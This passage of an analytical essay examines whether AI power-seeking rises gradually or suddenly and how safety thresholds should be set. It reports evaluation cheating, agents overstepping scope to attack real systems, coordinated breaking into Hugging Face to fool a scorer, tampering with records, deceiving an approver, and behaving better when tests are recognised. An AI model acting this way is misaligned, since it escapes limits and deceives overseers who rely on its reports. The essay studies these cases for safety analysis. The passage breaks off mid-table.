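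Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems show at most that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, not that an agent would try to do so in the first place. He is right about permanent disempowerment, but loss of control requires less. An agent that prevents people from switching it off has already taken away part of their control, even if its only goal is to finish a harmless task.

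His cleverest objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, each a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland over either room. If agents would do that, engineers could easily remove the danger by offering them a Dreamland. If agents would instead realise that Dreamland is just shutdown with more states, then counting states is not a good way to predict what they would do.

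A defender could reasonably answer that the rooms contain futures that really differ, while the states of Dreamland differ only in name. But this answer replaces the counting with a judgement about which differences an agent cares about, and the theorems were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

Thorstad also objects to assuming that an agent could easily have had a shuffled version of its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These four numbers can be assigned to the four actions in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. That doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because people don't acquire their values at random as they grow up. AI systems don't acquire theirs at random in training either.

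Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good one. The dispute is then about how reliably training gives a system the values its designers wanted. Thorstad is optimistic because language models understand morality fairly well. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else when it has tools and a task to complete. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, but he thinks that anyone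 who expects the motivation to be missing should give an argument for expecting this.

These objections weaken the case that almost any capable agent would seize power once its chances were good enough. But they don't establish premise 4, which says that a sudden danger is impossible, because a single kind of highly consistent system with the wrong values would make that premise false. Whether anyone will build such a system depends on training, and we can't determine it from the theorems or the graded view.

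### Losing control without a power grab

A defender of the graded view can reply that the worked examples describe the wrong kind of danger. In them, a system decides to take power at a particular moment, but people might instead lose control bit by bit, without any AI system trying to take it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways of classifying loss of control. Besides separating active from passive loss, writers distinguish decisive loss, a quick and open takeover, from accumulative loss, in which harms and weaknesses build up over years. Passive loss will often be gradual too, because people hand over decisions one at a time.

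Chin and colleagues summarise two accounts of how people could become powerless this way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could gradually loosen the connection between what people want and what the economy, culture and governments do. One reason is that these institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and they would need these less. Adam Bales describes three forms of disempowerment. The only one that sounds much like a power grab is domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future.

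Chin and colleagues add that control has levels and belongs to particular people. A hospital that lets software set its staff's shifts may gain control over its costs while the nurses lose control over their evenings. The hospital could also lose control of its schedules but keep control over whom it treats. Different people lose different kinds of control at different times, so there is no single moment when people as a whole lose it.

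People may also fail to notice this kind of loss because each step is small. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate makes to their weight. The dieter is right that each chocolate makes little difference, but still ends up heavier. Likewise, a government may be right that handing one more routine decision to an AI system hardly matters.

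The reply is good, but it doesn't fully support the four-premise argument, because passive loss doesn't require AI systems to have goals. A government could become unable to manage without a forecasting program that only answers questions. In that case, the danger depends on how much people rely on AI systems, not on how agentic the systems are, which counts against premise 3.

A slow process can also have a switching point. Barrett and colleagues describe accumulative loss as building up until it reaches a trigger point, where control is lost. For example, suppose AI systems run a country's electricity grid, and people can take over only if at least 20 trained operators are available. If there are 60 operators at first and 5 retire every year without being replaced, people can still take over after eight years but not after nine. Nothing dramatic happens in the ninth year, so people might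 not discover the loss until they need to take over.

Gradual and sudden loss of control can also be parts of one process. In the power grab example, the chance of success might rise from 50% to 70% because people had given the system more access and were checking it less, even if its goals, patience and abilities stayed the same. If the system were consistent enough, it would comply throughout that period and then stop.

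## Whether power-seeking in AI systems has risen gradually or suddenly

Nobody has seen an AI system comply for a long time and then seize power. But between September 2025 and December 2026, developers and outside testers caught many AI systems taking unauthorised actions. Their figures provide some evidence on whether such behaviour develops gradually or suddenly.

Most of this evidence is about unauthorised action, only some of which is power-seeking. Collecting passwords for later use is power-seeking, but looking up the answers to a test is not, because it gives the agent no power.

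### Tests before the summer of 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tested models in more than 180 artificial situations for covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it or deliberately withholding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions about 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to recall a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%. Some of the improvement may not have been real, because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did.

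The researchers were trying to change o3's behavior rather than its abilities, and they cut its rate of covert action about thirtyfold. This matters for the link between agency and danger because a system's tendency to misbehave can evidently change greatly while its abilities stay roughly the same.

By the end of that year, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a few weeks later, likewise described early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but at levels too low to cause it.

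### Cheating and real targets

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by July 2026, reports a less reassuring result. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, under rules about what it may touch. AISI counted it as cheating if a model went outside the scope of the task or broke a rule to take a shortcut. A language model read the transcripts and flagged the cheating.

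Every model that AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. The rate showed no clear trend as models became more capable, and AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on its capability. The automated monitor misses some cases, so the measured rates are lower bounds. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some wrote out the question of whether an action would be cheating and then took the action anyway.

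A more serious case came later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber task that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

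Seventeen of the actions came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). None came from the 44 runs of the other five models. The runs weren't independent, so the difference in rates isn't clear evidence of a jump between models. One agent left accounts and instructions where others could find them, and later agents used them. Most of the actions also came from one long effort by one agent.

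AISI thinks the agents did this to complete the task it had set them. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that the people were real. It calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do

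The largest incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can exploit a known software weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some of them found a way to exchange messages, and within days they had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two investigators to OpenAI, along with one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

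Most of the agents' attack on Hugging Face seems to have been an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR found that stealing the answers wasn't the main motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake nobody had noticed. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers to any task without solving it. But they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating, so they set out to fool it.

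The agents attacked a company to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented. They could have submitted the answers they already had.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds in a summary with the same title that some agents joined to find solutions to particular tasks, or to get credentials and computing infrastructure that the group could share. Seeking shared credentials and infrastructure is power-seeking on a small scale, but the purpose was still to pass a test. METR reports that the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, yet Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people; they were mostly worried about the scorer.

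The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mentions an agent that decided not to take part after judging another agent's conduct malicious. Other agents went beyond their own tasks and risked failing them to gather information for the group.

These findings have limits. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week from 7 July. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that the cuts didn't affect its conclusions except where marked. The evidence about motives comes largely from reasoning written by the agents under investigation, and AISI had found that models often cheat without writing any reasoning about it.

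### One pair of models, better and worse

In September, AISI tested three successive OpenAI models in a simulation, with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply chain attack, which puts harmful code into software that other people's programs rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. The targets were outside the scope of the test. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

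OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion about the same two newer models. Its *Safety overview* for Astra describes the model as better aligned than Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

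Both results could be right. AISI's simulation was designed to be difficult, and *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian article in Punto Informatico, reports that AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts before Astra proposed the attack. A model could keep to its limits more reliably in ordinary work and still break them more often when ordinary methods have failed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra had improved by one reasonable standard of conduct, but it still completed more attacks.

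AISI considers the main limitation of these results to be that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI still thinks it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico connects the decision with the kind of behaviour AISI had found. The decision shows that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to give up a planned launch, but not how much worse GPT-6.1 was than GPT-6, because either a small or a large change in behaviour could have led to it.

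OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, so it may behave worse outside them despite the similar scores. If it doesn't, then the tendency to exceed limits got worse in one version and returned to roughly its earlier level in the next, within about two months. That would be odd if the tendency followed directly from how agentic a system is.

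### Whether three points can show a step

AISI's simulation gives rates of 0%, 6.3% and 29.2% for three successive models. The last two rates can't establish whether the rise was smooth, because a straight line, a curve or a step could connect any two points. Adding the first model's rate provides only limited further evidence.

If the true rate rose by the same factor from each model to the next, GPT-5.5's true rate would have been about 1.4%, since going from 6.3% to 29.2% is a factor of about 4.6. The two percentages would fit 3 and 14 attacks in 48 runs each. If AISI also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, a model with that rate would complete no attacks about half the time, so the zero could as easily fit a gradual rise as a sudden one. To tell them apart, AISI would need hundreds of runs per model, preferably on versions saved at intervals during training, because two models with consecutive names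 can differ in many ways.

Release order is also a poor measure of agency. Astra is more capable than Sol, but OpenAI also changed the training data and how it graded behaviour, so nobody can attribute the difference between the two models to one property.

It is even harder to tell from a list of incidents whether power-seeking rose gradually or suddenly. Besides the July attack, Help Net Security mentions that Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests, and that an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for Australia's Medicare statistics. Such reports were scarce a year earlier, but companies were also now running far more agents, for longer and with more access, and people were looking harder for trouble. The number of incidents could double because there were twice as many agents, even if the agents behaved no differently.

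One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise is evidence of what well-informed people expected, not evidence that the agents changed abruptly. Greenblatt mentions that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. METR later listed whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly among the questions independent investigators should answer after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

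The attack grew quickly once it began. More than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours of the first message, and three days later about 700 were attacking Hugging Face. This did not require any agent to become more goal-directed, because each new participant made the board more useful to the next. The growth resembles that of an epidemic past its threshold, though part of it came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July.

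### How pass-or-fail scoring can create a jump

Researchers had reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the apparent suddenness often came from how researchers scored the answers.

If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time, it gets all five right only 3% of the time. At 70% per digit it gets 17% of the answers right, and at 90% it gets 59%. Giving credit only for perfect answers therefore shows almost no ability and then a rapid rise, while giving credit for each digit shows steady improvement. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

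Scoring explains many of the jumps, but not all. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their error in training drops below a certain level, even when the scoring is smooth.

The percentages from AISI's simulation count completed attacks, and an attack takes several steps. Suppose, for illustration, that Sol and Astra are equally willing to attack and each tries in 40% of runs. Suppose also that an attack has five steps, and that Sol completes each step 69% of the time and Astra 94%. Sol would then complete an attack in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.4%, almost exactly what AISI found, with no difference in their willingness to break the rules. A model that also tried in 40% of runs but completed each step only 40% of the time would complete an attack in about 0.4% of runs, and could easily complete none in testing.

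This can't be the whole explanation if AISI is right that Astra carried out a range of unauthorised attack activities, not only complete attacks, at a higher rate. But the example shows that a rate of completed attacks, like MacDermott and colleagues' score for the two mice, depends on both what a system tends to do and what it is able to do.

Scoring has the same effect in tests that measure only ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol and Astra on many separate attack tasks against real software. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test with a single objective, to take control of the best-protected part of a simulated company network.

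| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, unauthorised attack in simulation | Conduct and ability | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI, going beyond the authorised target | Conduct | 48% | 0% |
| AISI, protected company network | Ability | Never succeeded | Succeeded in every completed run |
| Irregular, easier tasks | Ability | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular, medium tasks | Ability | 15% | 30% |

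The company network shows the largest change in the table, from never succeeding to always succeeding. Across many separate tasks, the same two models show a large but partial and uneven improvement. Results on a single long task with one pass mark are almost bound to look like a sudden jump, because a model that completes nine-tenths of the task scores the same as one that fails at the start.

Time limits can also change when the jump appears to happen. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on the company network and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. Had AISI stopped every run after 24 hours, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have looked like the breakthrough. AISI has found more generally that raising compute limits changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. The result also depends on favourable conditions, since the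 models' safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network and responding, and a network configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned.

A jump in a model's score that comes from the scoring method can still correspond to a real danger. Partial credit is the right way to track a model's ability, but all-or-nothing scoring describes the consequences fairly well when harm requires every step to succeed, as in taking control of a network. In such cases, steady improvement at each step produces a steep rise in harm.

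### Consistent aims and inconsistent errors

The argument about power-seeking assumes that AI systems that fail will do so in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking whether models do the wrong thing because they steadily pursue the wrong goal or because they are inconsistent.

They had a model attempt each question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

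$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and closer to 1 for a model that picks a different answer each time.

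Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about what an AI system should do in situations that matter for safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. Longer attempts at the same question were also more inconsistent, although about as accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

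Among Qwen3 models, larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming for it over many steps.

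Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, the steep slope in the last section's power-grab example is less likely, because it requires a very consistent optimiser.

But their measure is the share of error that comes from inconsistency, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent in absolute terms. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and the share due to bias falls from half to one-fifth. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although its consistent error falls by 90%. The measure also compares separate attempts and doesn't capture what happens within one. If we treat AISI's runs as repeated attempts at one task, and score each as 1 if Astra completed an unauthorised attack and 0 if it didn't, the average is 0.292, the squared bias is 0.085 and the variance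 is 0.207. By this standard, inconsistency accounts for 71% of Astra's error and 94% of Sol's.

Yet in runs that ended in an attack, the model took a series of steps toward the same goal, including deceiving the people who might have stopped it. A system that pursues an attack with great persistence in three runs out of ten is unpredictable from run to run but goal-directed while it is attacking. Someone who expects only random accidents would be badly prepared for it.

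The July attack is harder to explain on the accident view. Hundreds of agents worked on one problem for days and, according to METR, reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduces variance, and they expect other ways of correcting errors to help too. The agents had some ways of correcting errors, since a few of them assigned work to the others and they had agreed signals for stopping or vetoing a step. This suggests that a group of inconsistent agents may be more consistent than its members.

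Hägele and colleagues also limit their own conclusion. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that where the objective is wrong, consistent error would dominate as models improve. A test that agents can pass by cheating is a plausible example of a wrong objective. The models they studied are also much older and weaker than those in the incidents of 2026.

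### How the rival views read this evidence

A defender of the tool view can point out that people set up every one of these failures. OpenAI and AISI gave agents tasks that some couldn't complete within the rules, and AISI also gave its agents open internet access and switched off the filters. The agents then pursued their assigned tasks. Like the torpedo that turns on its own submarine, they followed an imperfect copy of somebody else's goal. This explains AISI's July incident well and is close to AISI's own account. It doesn't explain as well why some agents put their own tasks at risk to help the group, because nobody had assigned them the group's project. Even if that was a malfunction, the best way to predict what the agents would do next was still to treat them as wanting a passing score.

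Someone who holds the step view will be more interested in why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They expected the scorer to check how they got their answers, though this check was imaginary. A habit of attacking wouldn't depend on this expectation, just as a rat that presses a lever from habit doesn't stop when the food turns bad, so the attack looks more like goal-directed control. It could still be a habit, because agents used unauthorised message boards for two months in training, and training could have rewarded them for joining in. Researchers could test this by giving one group of agents the same impossible tasks and convincing them that the scorer looks only at the answer. If these agents submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone, they would have passed something like Adams and Dickinson's test. Even then, the result would show only that these agents have the capacity. Earlier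 models may have had it too, since AISI had already caught every model it tested trying to cheat.

The record runs from small shortcuts to a coordinated attack without an obvious break, roughly as defenders of the graded view would expect. It fits less well with premise 3, that danger rises with a system's place on the scale. AISI found no trend between capability and the rate of cheating. OpenAI's training cut o3's covert actions to a small fraction without making it less of an agent, and the move from Sol to Astra reduced unauthorised action in one test and increased it in another. None of these tests measured agency itself, so they can't refute the premise, but they give little support to the idea that more agentic systems are more inclined to break rules.

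These findings give better support to the idea that a more capable system does more damage when it breaks the rules. AISI argues that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stayed the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. Premise 3 therefore holds as a claim about how much harm a system could do, but how often it tries depends at least as much on its training and the situation people put it in as on its capability.

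## When a graded view calls for concern and safeguards

A company about to release an AI agent has to decide whether to limit the agent's access, have people check its work, or hold it back, even while philosophers disagree on whether it has goals and researchers don't know whether power-seeking rises smoothly. People can set a concern threshold, a level at which extra safeguards become compulsory, without believing that anything in the system changes at that level. But they have to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold.

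### Asking whether a system is an agent

The simplest policy would require safeguards for every system that is an agent and none for the rest, so its results would depend on how "agent" was defined. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny agency to a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place on a reef to settle, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore don't attribute even basic agency to today's language models. The policy would cover vacuum cleaners under the first view, but under the second it would have exempted the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

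A more demanding definition wouldn't fix the policy. If the definition required goal-directed control, someone would have to run an equivalent of the rat experiment on each new model before any rule applied to it. The rules also wouldn't cover a system that had only acquired a dangerous habit, and companies would have a reason to design or describe their products so that they fell just outside the definition.

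The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a yes-or-no definition only to settle what the law covers. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A modest program that ranks job applicants can meet this definition. The heavier duties depend mainly on what people use the system for. A yes-or-no test is good enough for deciding what a law covers, as long as the law's rules make finer distinctions.

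### Safeguards in proportion to agency

If agency comes in degrees, it seems natural to increase safeguards gradually too. A regulator could give each system a score from 0 to 1 and require people to check that share of its actions, chosen at random. This would work better against long plans than against harm done in a single step. Suppose a system with a score of 0.5 needs five steps to do serious harm, and a reviewer who saw any of them would recognise the danger. The chance that all five escape review is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If one irreversible step is enough, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records, the chance of escaping review is 50%.

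The policy also needs a single score for agency, but agency has several dimensions and nobody knows how to add them up. Even with a score, danger might not rise in proportion to it. In the power-grab example, the highly consistent optimiser almost never makes an attempt when its chance of success is 50%, and almost always does at 70%. Safeguards that grew in proportion to that chance would increase by only two-fifths, so they would be excessive at 50% or far too weak at 70%.

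Published scales of autonomy measure how control is divided between a person and a machine. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how much of the driving is left to a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in when the agent needs permission, while an observer can only watch and stop it. The paper treats the level as a designer's decision, separate from the agent's capability. Such a scale helps users understand what they are responsible for, but it is a poor guide to danger by itself, because a weak agent with only an observer may be harmless and a very capable one may mislead its approver.

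Proportion works better as a rule about evidence, because the burden of proof can grow gradually even where a particular safeguard is either in place or not. Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the systems are unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers need to add limits on access inside the company, monitoring, and evidence that their models don't tend to deceive people.

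### Why laws draw exact lines on vague matters

A town may limit cars to 50 kilometres an hour, although a car at 51 is hardly more dangerous than one at 50. Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, object to such lines in science. They call it a pseudo-problem to ask when a machine becomes a robot, or when a cyborg stops being an organism, because the question forces people to draw an arbitrary line where there is no discrete transition.

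Nothing in the car changes at 50 km/h either, but there are other reasons for the limit. Drivers know what the law allows, the police can check it easily, and two people who drive at the same speed get the same treatment. The limit also blocks the reasoning of the heap paradox, in which each driver goes 1 km/h faster than a speed everyone has already accepted.

The age of majority has similar advantages. Some 17-year-olds have better judgement than some adults, but assessing the maturity of everyone who signed a contract would be slow, expensive and open to prejudice. England lowered the age from 21 to 18 in 1970. Either age is defensible, but 9 or 40 would not be, so there can be good reasons for putting a line within a certain range even if its exact position there is arbitrary. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in a 1928 dissent that where there has to be a line and no logic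 fixes it exactly, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is very wide of any reasonable mark.

AI companies have begun to choose numbers of this sort. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes laws that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors to themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days. The delay is meant to stop a new model from starting on its successor at once, which doesn't require a particular number of days. Yet the company chose less than a quarter of the shortest period its chief executive recommends. When a wide range of numbers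 is reasonable, the interests of whoever sets the line can decide where it falls.

The quantity must also be measurable. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can count calculations, but the count is only loosely related to danger. The European Commission can therefore also designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria that include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access.

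Company frameworks set thresholds closer to the danger itself, which makes the thresholds harder to measure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but listed long-range autonomy only as a subject for research. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came closer to setting a threshold for power-seeking. They described a level of instrumental reasoning at which, without further safeguards, the company could no longer rule out a model significantly undermining human control.

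### How much margin a threshold needs

A concern threshold should trigger safeguards before a system reaches a switching point, so it has to be lower than the best estimate of that point. Suppose that some measure of a system's abilities runs from 0 to 1, and researchers estimate that an abrupt change for the worse will come at 0.60, give or take 0.10. The change might then come at 0.50. Suppose also that tests can be off by 0.05, so a system that scores 0.45 might already be at 0.50. Finally, one new generation of models can add 0.08 before anyone has tested it. The highest safe threshold is

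$$0.60-0.10-0.05-0.08=0.37.$$

A threshold of 0.35 or 0.36 would work just as well, but 0.55 would be a mistake, even though it is below the best estimate of the switching point.

This calculation assumes that both errors are at their worst at once. That is unlikely if they are independent, so a common method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a combined error of 0.11 instead of 0.15, and a threshold of about 0.41.

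There is reason to prefer the more cautious figure for AI systems, since tests tend to understate the danger. Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of policy changes that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which would make scores too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves better whenever it notices a test will look too safe, and repeating the test won't correct the error.

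The frequency of testing matters as much as its accuracy. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. If a system can gain 0.08 in three months, it can gain 0.16 in six, and the threshold in the example falls to 0.29. Eliminating measurement error would raise it only to 0.34.

The growth term is also the hardest to estimate. Anthropic's early policy called for a buffer that would still hold after its models were scaled up sixfold, but in 2024 the company admitted it couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, which leaves the distance open. The 2026 risk report warns that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, a margin based on past growth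 could be much too small.

### A threshold that the measurements straddled

Anthropic ran into these difficulties with one of its thresholds in 2026. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is contributing to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

In November METR published an 11-week study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was therefore quite possible that the true rate was well above double the earlier one. Someone who wanted to be nearly certain of acting before the true rate reached double would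 have had to act when the estimate was about 1.36, assuming errors of the same relative size.

The choice of what to measure made an even larger difference than the error. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic had clarified in April that its threshold concerns the pace of progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers. The company would have been far past a threshold of "double" on productivity but roughly at it on the pace of progress.

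*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy covers progress that the company either observes or expects. Acting on a forecast is a way to include the growth term.

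The same case shows that experts can disagree about whether a system has crossed a line while agreeing about how dangerous it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if a system can cross it while still fairly safe.

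A threshold also needs someone to enforce it. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated its plans from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

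### Conditions that matter in combination

People could list the conditions that make power-seeking possible and require safeguards when a system meets several of them, instead of scoring its agency. A short list would include how long the system's plans can run, how much it does without human involvement, whether it affects the world directly, and what money, passwords or computers it can use.

Suppose that serious harm requires all four conditions, each present to a degree between 0 and 1, and that the danger is their product. Each condition then matters more when the others are high. If all four are at 0.2, the danger is 0.0016, and raising one of them to 0.8 adds about 0.005. If the other three are already at 0.8, raising the last one from 0.2 to 0.8 adds about 0.31, which is 64 times as much. Giving a payment card to a weak chatbot may therefore hardly matter, while giving the same card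 to an agent that already plans well and runs unsupervised may matter more than any improvement in the model.

Real conditions aren't independent in this way, because a system that plans well may find its own access. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were supposed to be isolated, so they should have had no direct effect on the outside world. A sensible list would include the access a system could plausibly obtain as well as the access its operators have granted.

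The table shows that counting the conditions isn't enough either. The safeguards in the last column are illustrations and don't come from any existing rule.

| System | Carries out long plans | Acts without approval | Affects the world directly | Controls money, passwords or computers | Reasonable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes | No | None beyond ordinary product safety |
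| Chatbot without tools | To some degree | No | No | No | Checks on its advice where people rely on it |
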